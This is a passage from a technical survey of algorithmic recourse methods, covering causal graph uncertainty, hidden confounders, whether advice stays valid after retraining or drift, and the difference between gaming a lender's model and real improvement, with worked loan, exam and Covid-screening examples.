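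This solution relies on hard interventions. If the applicant saves more and pays off some debt but otherwise keeps the same habits, the causal link between savings and debt remains, and its direction still matters. Savings may also reduce debt while debt prevents saving, but the candidate graphs exclude this possibility because they cannot contain loops.

Li and colleagues propose two searches, both of which list every graph in the equivalence class and fit a Gaussian process to each. The worst-case search looks for the action that takes the least effort and passes the test under all the graphs. The weighted search gives each graph a weight and requires the action to pass under graphs that together hold a chosen share of the total weight, such as 80%.

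There may be no action that works under every candidate graph. Suppose salary is the only feature the applicant can change, the lender looks only at savings, and the data don't show whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary. If savings affect salary, a raise doesn't change savings, so no raise can get the applicant approved under both graphs. In a test that Li and colleagues built to show this, the worst-case search found advice for all 100 people with up to 15 candidate graphs. As they added the last five graphs, the number fell to 95, 66, 38, 9 and 0.

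The main experiments used 1,000 refused people per setting. The table gives the number who received advice, then the number for whom it worked under the true model. The weighted search required advice to work in 80% of the graphs for the first two rows and in half of them for the loan tests.

| Test | One graph picked at random | Worst-case search | Weighted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945 / 557 | 906 / 896 | 925 / 882 |
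| 20 features, 20 graphs | 433 / 181 | 341 / 251 | 436 / 184 |
| Loans, 4 graphs, direct saving allowed | 946 / 912 | 937 / 925 | 937 / 909 |
| Loans, 4 graphs, no direct saving | 240 / 199 | 200 / 186 | 225 / 191 |
| Loans, 8 graphs, direct saving allowed | 924 / 907 | 922 / 921 | 933 / 922 |
| Loans, 8 graphs, no direct saving | 143 / 121 | 19 / 17 | 202 / 186 |

In the test with three features, advice based on a randomly chosen graph failed for about 40% of the people who received it. The worst-case search reduced this to 1% and left fewer people without advice than one might expect.

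With 20 features, relaxing the worst-case requirement increased the number of people who received advice from 341 to 436, but the number of true successes fell from 251 to 184. The number of people who would follow the advice and be refused again rose from 90 to 252. The weighted search did hardly better than picking a graph at random.

Much of the fall comes from the design of this test. The features form a chain, and the arrows start from a different feature in each of the 20 graphs. In the true graph they start from feature 1, which affects all the others, but in the other 19 graphs feature 1 affects nothing. Because every graph has the same weight, 95% of the weight is on graphs that are wrong about feature 1, one of the two features that people could change. An action can pass under 80% of the graphs even if it ignores the real effects of feature 1. All 436 recommendations passed a second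 check on new samples from the fitted models, but that check used the same graphs and weights.

Unequal weights can work better or worse than equal ones. In a separate test on 500 people, 205 received advice under equal weights, and 162 of them succeeded. When Li and colleagues put 80% of the weight on the true graph, all 236 people who received advice succeeded. When they put it on a wrong graph, chosen because it overstated the benefits of easy actions, only 38 of the 258 people who received advice succeeded. A lender that judged the method by how many people received advice would therefore have preferred the misleading weights.

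### When graph uncertainty matters for loans

The loan tests use almost the same simulated applicants as the earlier experiments by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues. In the version with four graphs, the arrow between education and income can point either way, and so can the arrow between loan amount and repayment period. The version with eight graphs also treats the arrow between income and savings as uncertain. The four extra graphs imply different patterns in the data, so enough records could in principle rule them out. Li and colleagues included them to make the problem harder.

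When applicants could save directly, uncertainty about the graph hardly mattered. The worst-case search found advice for more than 90% of them, and that advice almost always worked. Savings have no descendants in the true graph, so saving more has no side effects to mispredict. The impossibility result has the same exception.

When applicants could not save directly, uncertainty about the graph mattered a great deal. With eight graphs, the worst-case search found advice for only 19 people in 1,000. Their average cost was about a tenth of that under the weighted search, so they had probably only just missed approval. The weighted search advised 202 people and succeeded for 186, so relaxing the worst-case requirement seems well worthwhile here.

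That success depended on a convenient threshold. When Li and colleagues required advice to pass under five of the eight graphs instead of four, the number of people who received advice fell from 202 to 31. Exactly four of the graphs have an arrow from income to savings, as the true graph does. Most of the advice probably relied on savings rising with income, which is enough to pass under those four. If the true arrow had pointed the other way, the same search could have recommended the same raises, and many of them would have failed.

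Li and colleagues recommend telling people the weighted share of graphs under which an action works and which graphs it fails under. This is more honest than giving the recommendation alone, though an applicant would need the disagreement between graphs explained in plain words, such as "this works only if you save part of any extra income". They supplied the equivalence class instead of estimating it from data, so their results don't account for estimation errors. The number of graphs can also grow exponentially with the number of undirected links, and they have not tested densely connected features.

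### Hidden common causes

Every method so far assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once. Family wealth could easily violate this assumption, since it may help someone into a well-paid career and also put money in their account. Part of the link between salaries and balances would then come from family wealth, and the fitted savings equation would overstate how much a raise increases savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues described a known causal graph without hidden common causes as the minimum for causal reasoning from observational data alone. If this requirement isn't met, they suggested, lenders could run experiments or recommend only actions whose effects can still be determined from the data.

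A year later, von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, proposed calculating the best and worst results that the data allow. Their method works with features that have a limited number of values. Suppose that salary and balance are each either low or high. However complicated the hidden factors are, a person's balance can respond to salary in only four ways:

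- it is always low
- it is always high
- it is high only if salary is high
- it is high only if salary is low

The method treats the share of people of each type as unknown. It searches all combinations of shares that would reproduce the records and finds the lowest and highest chance that an action would succeed.

An invented example shows how much hidden causes matter. Suppose that 20% of people with low salaries have a high balance, compared with 80% of people with high salaries. An applicant with a low salary and a low balance wants to know whether a high salary would bring a high balance. If salary and balance have no hidden common cause, each of the four types makes up the same share of both salary groups. Between 60% and 80% of people must then be of the type that would have a high balance on a high salary and a low balance on a low one. The applicant belongs to the 80% who would have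 a low balance on a low salary, which includes everyone of that type. Dividing 60% and 80% by 80% puts the applicant's chance of success between 75% and 100%.

If there may be a hidden common cause, the mix of types can differ between the two salary groups, and the high earners provide no information about how a low earner would respond. The chance of success could be anything from 0% to 100%. With only these two features, the lender could then guarantee that a raise would lead to approval only if it would approve the applicant whatever happened to the balance.

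Knowing which features share a hidden cause can narrow the range. With more features, the graph can also rule out some responses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the action that takes the least effort among those whose lowest possible average score is above 0.5. This still guarantees success only on average, though they note that one could instead require the worst possible outcome to pass. They report that preliminary experiments found such actions in some cases, but give no figures.

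The method also needs a known graph, and the calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of ways a feature can respond to its causes grows so quickly. A yes-or-no feature with three yes-or-no causes can respond in 256 ways. If a feature and its two causes each have five levels, the number is about 300 quadrillion. For now, the method is more useful for showing how much a hidden common cause could matter than for advising bank customers.

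### Ignoring causes is also an assumption

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues respond to the general objection that causal models assume too much by arguing that advice from a nearest counterfactual explanation also depends on a causal assumption, which is that features do not affect one another. The assumptions in a causal graph are at least explicit, so lenders and applicants can challenge them.

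The reply is right about advice. In a causal graph, leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows an effect of any size, however small. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), which is not about recourse, gives an example with a hidden common cause. With the correct graph, the range for one effect was 0.01 to 0.41 at its widest. Adding two arrows that didn't exist widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67, which still contained the correct range. Assuming that all features are independent removes every arrow between them, so it is about as strong as a causal assumption can be.

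But this doesn't prove that a rough causal model gives better advice than no model. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) argues that even if the true relations aren't straight lines, assuming straight lines captures more about them than assuming independence. The loan example shows how that can go wrong. The applicant really saves 30% of any extra salary, and the lender has to guess the rate:

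| Savings rate the lender assumes | Raise it recommends | Total after the raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no effect) | $25,000 | $262,500 (approve) |
| 20% | $12,500 | $231,250 (approve) |
| 30% | $10,000 | $225,000 (approve) |
| 40% | $8,333 | $220,833 (refuse) |

A guess of 40% is closer to the truth than a guess of zero, but only the 40% guess leads to a refusal. When a side effect helps the applicant, ignoring it is safe and overestimating it is dangerous. The opposite is true when a side effect hurts, as in the earlier example from Plečko and colleagues, where people spend part of any extra income. Ignoring that effect leads to a refusal, while overestimating it leads to a larger raise than necessary.

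To give advice that works, a lender needs to know whether each side effect helps or hurts and how large a harmful one could be at most. It can then plan for the worst plausible case. This is much less than a full structural causal model, but more than a classifier provides. The lender doesn't need exact equations, which mainly help keep down the effort required of applicants. Most recent work still assumes more causal knowledge. For example, Avasarala and colleagues assume access to the causal model and leave uncertainty about the graph to future research, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* also assumes a graph without loops.

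An applicant can also correct some of the lender's mistakes before reapplying. Suppose the lender recommends a $10,000 raise and says it expects the applicant to have $28,000 in the bank by then. The heir who saves only 10% of salary will see the balance stop at $26,000 and can save another $2,000 before reapplying. This combines a causal recommendation with the kind of target a nearest counterfactual explanation provides, and the target is correct even if the savings equation is wrong. It works because the applicant can change the balance directly. A patient whose blood pressure hasn't fallen as predicted after a change of diet can see that the prediction was wrong, but can't set their blood pressure to the target.

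## Whether the advice still holds when the person reapplies

An applicant may need a year to save $5,000 or find a better-paid job. A structural counterfactual doesn't account for that time. It holds the person's background variables fixed, as if nothing changed except the action and its effects. In the loan example, the applicant's balance was $2,500 above 30% of salary, perhaps because of a frugal year. If the next year is ordinary, a $10,000 raise brings the balance to $25,500 instead of $28,000. The lender's total is then $212,500, so the lender refuses again.

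In 2020, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed a Gaussian-process method for individuals and a method that averages over similar people. They suggested choosing between the two based on what the background variables represent. If these are mostly lasting facts about the person, it makes sense to hold them fixed. If they include conditions that may change between two loan applications, averaging over similar people may be more appropriate. A lender can also use different methods for different features.

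But one background variable can contain both kinds of fact. The applicant's $2,500 might come partly from low rent, which will continue, and partly from frugal spending that year, which may not. Plečko and colleagues therefore split each background variable into a part that stays the same and a part that takes a new value before the second decision.

### A repeated exam

Their main example is a student who fails an exam and gets the advice to attend office hours before retaking it. The score is

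score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student attended and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ability stays the same between attempts, while stress and sleep take new values.

A student with ability 1, stress 1 and sleep −1 who did not attend office hours scores 0 and fails. If the student attends office hours before the second attempt, the expected score is 3, with a variance of 2 from stress and sleep, and the chance of passing is about 92%. The paper gives 76% because it omits the coefficient of 2 on ability.

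The university can't observe ability, however. It knows only that the student scored 0 without office hours, which could mean average ability and an ordinary fortnight, or high ability and a bad fortnight. Among students with that first score, the expected second score after office hours is 1, with a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is one half.

A structural counterfactual would instead predict a score of exactly 1 and a certain pass. The same problem affects recourse in general, because the advice that takes the least effort to follow usually brings people exactly to the threshold. If their circumstances are then as likely to get worse as to get better, they have only about a 50% chance of passing, even though the prediction was that they certainly would.

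The same calculation works for other first scores. In the last column, ability also takes new values, as it would if we averaged over people similar to this student.

| First score | Everything fixed | Only ability fixed | Everything takes new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 0% | 36% | 50% |
| −3 | 0% | 14% | 50% |

A student who scored 0 and ignores the advice still has a 29% chance of passing on the second attempt. Attending office hours raises this to 50%. A university that credited its advice for every later pass would greatly overstate the benefit.

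### What ordinary records can reveal

A lender normally has one record per person, taken before anyone acts on advice. Plečko and colleagues set out two conditions, which they call *post-recourse stability*, under which such records are still informative about what happens afterwards:

- For features that the action can't affect, the background variables stay the same.
- For features that it can affect, the lasting part of the background variable stays the same, and the changing part has the same distribution as before.

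The exam meets the second condition if students are as rested and relaxed before the second attempt as before the first. If stress typically rises by 1 and sleep falls by 1, the student who scored 0 has a 14% chance of passing instead of 50%.

When both conditions hold and no unrecorded factor affects several features, balances will vary among people who have just had a raise to $85,000 in the same way as among people in the lender's records who already earn that much. But the lender can't tell from those records what a particular applicant's balance will be.

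To estimate this, the method uses the person's *quantile*, or rank among people with the same values for the feature's causes. Someone with a larger balance than 80% of people on the same salary has a quantile of 0.8. A *copula*, a function that links two sets of ranks, describes how ranks before the action relate to ranks after it. The paper uses Frank's copula, in which a number, τ, sets the strength of the link. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank is independent of the old one. In the exam, τ is about 0.46, though the link there has a slightly different shape from Frank's.

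The calculation has four steps:

1. Learn from the records how each feature varies among people with the same causes.
2. Find the person's rank for each feature that the action affects.
3. Draw many possible new ranks from the copula, given the old rank.
4. Convert these into feature values, using the new values of the causes, and apply the lender's model.

Ordinary records can't reveal τ because each person appears in them only once. Plečko and colleagues suggest trying several values and checking how much the answer changes. They also state, incorrectly, that a person's expected new rank equals the old one for any τ between 0 and 1. The expected rank moves towards the middle as τ falls, so an applicant with an unusually large balance should expect to lose some of that advantage.

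One test of the method used the records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, a loan secured on the borrower's home, and an assumed causal graph for ten features. It simulated an action for refused applicants who had missed payments on more than 30% of their accounts and had used more than half of their credit limits. The action raised the share of accounts without missed payments to 85% and cut credit use to 20%. The predicted scores spread out more as τ fell from 1 to 0.7.

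The applicants are real, but the data include no second applications, so the experiment can't show which value of τ is right. The action is also barely feasible. Someone with 20 accounts, 13 of them without missed payments, would have to open 27 new ones and never miss a payment to reach 85%, yet the causal model holds the number of accounts constant.

### Whether averages over similar people are enough

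Plečko and colleagues argue that recourse needs counterfactual reasoning, which uses what a person's past reveals about their background variables. They argue that interventional reasoning, which considers how an action turns out across a population, is not enough. In their example, a lender looks at four yes-or-no features and approves anyone who has at least three. An applicant with none of them acquires the first and the fourth. Nobody can have the third feature without the first, and half of the people with the first also have the third.

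The true chance of success is therefore one half. The interventional calculation that Plečko and colleagues criticise gives zero because it holds the third feature constant. The group method by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues lets that feature change and gives the correct answer of one half.

The exam example supports counterfactual reasoning much better than the example with four features. The group method gives every student who missed office hours a 50% chance, whether the first score was 0.5 or −3, because it ignores that score, which is evidence of ability. The correct figures are 57% and 14%, respectively. In the four-feature example, ignoring the past does no harm, because the absence of the third feature gives no information about someone who lacked the first.

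### Learning from people who reapply

A lender could estimate τ from *recourse data*, which record the same people before and after they act. Only refused applicants have a reason to act, so their ranks are not typical of the population. Plečko and colleagues allow for this by estimating how the new ranks depend on the old ones, without assuming that the old ones are evenly spread. They also provide a statistical test of whether Frank's copula fits. A poor fit may mean that the old and new ranks are related in a different way or that circumstances have changed systematically between applications.

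With enough recourse data, the lender can drop the copula and the stability conditions and instead predict each feature's value after the action from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the paper proves that using the old value multiplies the unavoidable error variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's noise before and after the action. In the exam example, ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls from 6 to 10/3. Estimating the extra relationship adds some error, so the gain appears only in large samples.

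To test these methods, Plečko and colleagues fitted equations to some of the home-equity features and simulated the second applications. In one version, Frank's copula linked old and new ranks, with τ at two-thirds. In the other, everyone's new rank was a random point between the old rank and the top. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs, the test had about the right rate of false alarms in the first version and usually detected the problem in the second. Predictions that used the old values came closest to the simulated truth there, and those based on the copula did worst. A change in which nobody's rank falls is easy to detect, so the test may miss subtler ones.

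With real recourse data, the method can correct for who chooses to act if that choice depends only on recorded features. But people who follow advice and reapply are probably more determined than those who give up, and lenders don't record determination. The results of those who reapply would make the advice look more effective than it would be for everyone else.

### When the lender changes its model

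All these calculations keep the lender's model fixed, but lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how much advice still works after retraining. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained the same kind of model on a second dataset and counted how many of the recommended profiles the second model rejected.

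For bail records from 1978 and 1980, advice from the method by Wachter and colleagues failed in 98% of cases with logistic regression but in fewer than 1% with a random forest. Both kinds of model were at least 94% accurate in both years, so high accuracy did not guarantee that the advice would last.

In a second test, Rawal and colleagues compared the German credit data with the corrected edition of the same dataset. They could include causal recourse in this test because a causal graph was available. The table shows the share of advice that failed under the new model.

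| Lender's model | Nearest counterfactual | Integer programme | Causal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| Boosted trees | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Larger neural network | 0% | 0% | no advice found |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The random forest in the causal test was 65% accurate on the original data, compared with 73% in the other tests, so the methods weren't tested on the same model. The "new" data also came from correcting coding errors, not from changes over time. Still, it isn't surprising that causal recourse did no better overall, since knowing how salary affects savings doesn't help predict the lender's next model.

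Rawal and colleagues also explain why low-effort advice is fragile. Methods that minimise effort tend to recommend profiles just above the threshold, and these are more likely to fail than profiles well above it if retraining moves the threshold slightly in a random direction. Suppose the lender in the loan example raises its threshold from $225,000 to $230,000. An applicant who saved $5,000 or got a $10,000 raise now falls short. The $25,000 raise, recommended when the effect of salary on savings is ignored, still works because it brings the total to $262,500. Causal recourse saves the applicant effort here partly by removing this accidental safety margin.

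For some features, meeting the lender's requirement automatically leaves a margin. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of a feature that is either 0 or 1, where the lender requires a value above some threshold between them. Someone who moves from 0 to 1 stays approved even if the threshold changes, as long as it remains below 1.

For other features, the paper's method, ROAR, adds a margin by seeking advice that works under the worst model change within a set limit. The choice of limit affects the cost. In the loan example, if the weights on salary and balance could each fall by 10%, the applicant would have to save $10,000 to be safe, twice the original amount. If the two reductions could total at most 10%, $8,333 would be enough. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) finds the lowest-cost robust advice under this tighter kind of limit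 for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. On real datasets, this sometimes reduced the cost by several orders of magnitude compared with limiting each weight separately.

*ElliCE* (2026) protects against a different kind of change, in which a lender switches to another model that fits the same data almost equally well. Many such models may exist, and a lender could reasonably choose any of them. The method approximates this group, called the *Rashomon set*, with an ellipsoid. This gives a formula for the worst score that any model in the ellipsoid would assign, and the method searches for advice that passes even with that score.

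### Who provides the safety margin

Robust methods make applicants do extra work so that lenders remain free to change their models. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) examined the consequences in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, using ROAR, *ElliCE* and a third method. Advice that still held after retraining tended to lead applicants to profiles common among people with good outcomes and uncommon among people with bad ones. Such profiles often reflect how the majority lives, so applicants have fewer ways to qualify. Some methods kept pushing people towards these profiles after the advice could get no more reliable.

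Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders share the work. When a lender updates its model, it could train several about equally accurate ones and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models would do so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten models, an applicant with a 50% chance of being approved by a random model has a 99.9% chance that at least one would approve them. For an applicant with a 10% chance, the figure is 65%.

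The formula overestimates how much of the advice will hold for a whole group of applicants, because the lender deploys only one model and different applicants may need different models for their advice to hold. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice that held, mostly where that share had been neither very low nor very high. Sometimes the advice did not all hold under any available model. The old and new models were trained on random halves of the same dataset, so the results apply to routine retraining and not to a change in the population.

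A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) attributes this suggestion to Wachter and colleagues, but focuses on model changes that recourse itself causes. A promise protects the applicant from any new model without requiring extra effort from them. The lender takes on the risk that conditions worsen in the meantime, so it would probably keep the period short.

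### Drift over time

Advice can fail even if the model never changes, because the applicant's other features may drift. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, treat a person's features as a time series, with new background variables at every step. They prove that nobody can work out the exact structural counterfactual for a future date unless the background variables don't vary. Averages over similar people remain correct if the process has no trend. They also prove that for any safety margin, some trend will defeat it, but this is less alarming than it sounds because the proof can make the trend as steep as necessary.

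Their own method forecasts the person's features at the date when the action should be complete. It draws many possible futures and adjusts the action until it works in all of them. They tested it on the simulated loan applicants from Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, with long-term and seasonal trends added. All the methods used causal equations that a neural network learned from data up to step 50. For each step, the table shows the share of advice that worked if people completed it then. The first three methods used the larger of two safety margins.

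| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual counterfactuals | 92% | 65% | 66% | 24% |
| Averages over similar people | 78% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| No causal model | 91% | 54% | 57% | 17% |
| Forecasts | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

The forecasts helped a lot, but by step 100 their results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Drift did much less damage on the income and employment data, where even the advice without a causal model worked for 93% of people at step 100. On the reoffending data, the forecasts underestimated the trend and worked for 78% of people at step 100, compared with 87% for averages over similar people with the smaller margin.

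In the loan simulation, income drifted and applicants could change their savings directly. The methods without forecasts recommended saving and left income alone. Saving looks safe in a fixed world because it has no side effects to mispredict, but here an applicant could save the full amount and still be refused the loan because their income had changed. The first stability condition in the framework by Plečko and colleagues rules this out by assumption.

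Since De Toni and colleagues chose the trends themselves, the figures don't show how quickly real advice goes out of date. Banks have records of people who reapply, but these are usually proprietary. A lender could also use these records to estimate τ.

De Toni and colleagues argue that issuing new advice later can't solve the problem, because the new action would also take time. This is convincing when the action is to get a degree, but less so when it is to raise a bank balance, since an applicant who is $1,200 short after a year can probably save the rest in a few months.

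### Errors in the recorded features

The advice may also be based on slightly inaccurate data, a problem Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf address in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. By their definition, as De Toni and colleagues adapt it, robust advice must work for every profile that a small change to the person's features could produce. These changes are additive interventions, so their effects spread to other features.

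Suppose the applicant's true salary and balance could each be up to $1,000 lower than the lender's file shows. If these are separate clerical errors, the true total could be $6,000 lower, and the applicant should save $6,200 instead of $5,000. In the causal version, a salary $1,000 lower also reduces the balance by $300. The total could then be $7,500 lower, so the applicant should save $6,500. The causal version makes sense for small real differences in a person's circumstances. For a typing mistake, it recommends saving more than necessary, because an error in the recorded salary doesn't lower the actual balance.

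A wider margin doesn't always make advice more reliable. In the tests on income and employment data, De Toni and colleagues found that widening the margin tenfold reduced the validity of advice based on similar people from 98% to 54% at step 50. A wider margin should only make the requirement stricter, so the search probably failed to find suitable actions.

The lender can avoid part of the problem by stating the advice as a target of $30,000 in the bank. An applicant who really has $24,000 can see that they need $6,000 more. The lender then has to allow only for a possible error in salary, which adds $200 to the target.

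## Changing the decision or changing what it predicts

Advice can still work when a person reapplies, despite any changes since the first application, and yet leave them no better able to repay the loan. Nearest counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both look for the easiest way to change the lender's decision, but the lender bases that decision on a prediction of repayment. *Acceptance* is a changed decision, and *improvement* is a real change in the outcome the lender is trying to predict. An action that brings acceptance without improvement is called *gaming*. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

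### Causes and effects of creditworthiness

Gaming is possible because a feature can predict repayment without affecting it. People who struggle with their bills tend to use most of the credit on their cards, so a lender's model may learn to penalise heavy use. The causal graph might look like this:

income → ability to repay → share of credit used

income → lender's score ← share of credit used

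A raise makes the loan easier to repay and later reduces the share of credit used, so the higher score is justified. Directly lowering the share of credit used raises only the score. Suppose someone owes $8,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000 and opens two more cards, with a combined limit of $15,000, that they never use. Their share of credit used falls from 80% to 32%, but they are no better able to repay a loan.

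Causal recourse doesn't prevent this. The graphs Karimi and colleagues use connect features to one another but leave out the outcome the lender wants to predict. Such a graph would correctly predict that the new cards lead to approval.

The same change in a feature can be gaming or improvement, depending on how the person achieves it. Paying off $4,800 of the debt would also reduce the share of credit used to 32%, and would make a new loan easier to repay. A method that sorts features into causes and effects can't distinguish these two actions unless the lender also records the debt.

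A feature can also predict an outcome because both have the same hidden cause. In 2021, König and colleagues described an insurer whose model associates minivans with low risk because defensive drivers tend to buy them. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a lower premium but is no less likely to crash. Similarly, in the loan example, if savers repay mainly because they are careful people, someone who saves an extra $5,000 on the lender's advice may not repay as reliably as other people with that balance.

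### Recourse that aims at improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replaced the target of the search. They add the outcome to the causal model, as a variable separate from the lender's prediction of it. The method then looks for the lowest-cost action a that satisfies

P(good outcome | do(a), the person's data) ≥ γ

where do(a) means that the person carries out the action and γ is a chosen confidence, such as 90%. The lender's model doesn't appear in this condition at all.

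The paper's main example is a hospital that wants to admit only visitors who are free of Covid. Instead of testing them, it uses a model to predict infection from vaccination and symptoms. In the paper's deliberately simple equations, 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of Covid, and symptoms are misleading 5% of the time. The shares below follow from those equations.

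| Visitor | Share of visitors | Free of Covid | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 43% | 99% | admit | admit |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 7% | 35% | refuse | refuse |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 7% | 65% | admit | refuse |
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 43% | 0.5% | refuse | refuse |

The original model admits anyone without symptoms, so the easiest way to be admitted is to suppress a cough with cough drops. Causal recourse recommends this, and a nearest counterfactual explanation would too. Only 5% of the people admitted this way are free of Covid.

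The last column shows the results after the hospital retrains its model on equal numbers of records from before and after people follow the advice. Symptoms have become less informative, so the new model also requires vaccination. The cough drops now work only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those originally refused. The new model also rejects unvaccinated visitors who never had symptoms, although about two in three of them are healthy and none tried to game the model.

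Improvement-focused recourse would recommend vaccination instead. Like causal recourse, it has an individual version, which needs the full structural causal model, and a group version, which needs only the causal graph. Nobody knows whether a refused visitor is really infected or whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the individual version draws a possible present outcome using the probability that the model gives for this person. It then applies Pearl's three steps as if that outcome were known. The person's chance of improvement is the share of good outcomes over many draws.

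The group version averages over similar people, as it does in causal recourse. In the hospital example, the only other feature is symptoms, which vaccination affects, so the group version gives every visitor a 91% chance of being free of Covid after vaccination. The individual version gives 99.5% for an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. That visitor is almost certainly infected, as the equations predict for unvaccinated people, so their background variable probably has its usual value, for which vaccination prevents infection.

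### From improvement to acceptance

A person who improves still needs the lender's score to reflect the improvement. König and colleagues prove that the score stays accurate after an action on the causes of repayment if three conditions hold: the score is the true probability of repayment given the features, no unrecorded factor affects several variables at once, and the records already include people like those the applicants will become. In the group version, the average score after the action therefore equals the chance of improvement.

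This gives a lower limit on the chance of acceptance. Let t be the decision threshold and η the share of people accepted after the action. Accepted people have scores of at most 1, and refused people have scores of at most t, so the average score γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% of people are accepted. In the hospital example, the formula guarantees that at least 82% of vaccinated visitors get in, and the true figure is 87%. The guarantee is much weaker for a strict lender with a threshold of 0.9, where a 95% chance of improvement guarantees only that at least half of applicants are accepted.

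In the individual version, the ordinary score can be too low because it doesn't use the person's earlier data. König and colleagues therefore propose that when someone reapplies, the lender use their old features, their new features and the action they took to judge the application. This makes the prediction more accurate, but two people with identical current files could get different decisions because their previous files differed.

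Improvement may also go unrewarded when the thing being allocated is scarce. König and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the decision threshold may then rise. For example, a college with 500 places can't admit everyone who becomes qualified by following its advice.

### How the methods compared

König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated populations, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table gives results for the individual versions of causal recourse and ICR, both with a target of 90%. The refitted models were trained on the same data and were about as accurate as the original.

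| Population | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 47% | 100% | 72% | 2.36 |
| | ICR | 90% | 100% | 98% | 3.70 |
| Two causes, one effect | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 24% | 100% | 71% | 2.24 |
| | ICR | 91% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
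| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.10 |
| | ICR | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10.38 |
| Covid screening | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| | ICR | 89% | 89% | 89% | 1.61 |

The difference is clearest in the programming test, where an employer predicts skill from experience, education and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The two older methods recommended improving the GitHub profile, for example by adding more *commits* (recorded changes to code). Everyone who followed this advice was accepted, but nobody became a better programmer. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience, at about a hundred times the cost of causal recourse. The researchers chose the costs, setting one more level of education equal to 50,000 commits,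 so the ratio has little meaning outside the simulation. In the version of the paper König and colleagues published in 2023, the average cost across the tests was 4.3 for individual ICR and 1.3 for individual causal recourse.

Gaming wasn't possible in the population with three causes, yet fewer than half of the people who followed the older methods' advice improved. Those methods bring people just over the threshold of 0.5, so we should expect about half of them to have a good outcome. This shortfall comes from the size of the recommended changes, and a stricter threshold would reduce it.

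In König and colleagues' Covid screening example, refitted models accepted everyone who followed the two older methods' advice but only 89% of those who followed ICR's. This result doesn't support their conclusion that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow the older methods' advice. The refitted models still relied on symptoms because they were trained on data from before anyone took cough drops.

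The group version of ICR often missed its target. In the Covid test, only 81% of people improved when the target was 90%. König and colleagues explain that the matching group can include people the model already accepts, who tend to do better after the action than those who were refused.

All these results assume correct causal knowledge, including knowledge of what causes the outcome, so ICR requires more causal knowledge than causal recourse does. A less demanding option is to keep an existing method but limit its recommendations to changes in causes of the outcome. König and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for cases where the equation for the outcome is unknown. A lender could apply the same restriction to nearest counterfactual explanations if it knew which features cause the outcome.

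Avasarala and colleagues count *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (2025), by Kanamori, Kobayashi, Hara and Takagi, among the studies that encourage improvement rather than manipulation. The long term matters in lending because a lender learns whether its advice improved anything only as the borrower repays or defaults. Records of those outcomes would be better evidence than an assumed causal graph, but they would take years to collect and cover only the people the lender approved.

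### When many people follow the same advice

One person who games a lender's model has little effect on it, but if thousands do, the lender's next model will learn from their records. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask when advice still works after many people have followed it and the model has been retrained. They call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible retrained model still accepts every profile that the old model accepted, whatever proportion of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

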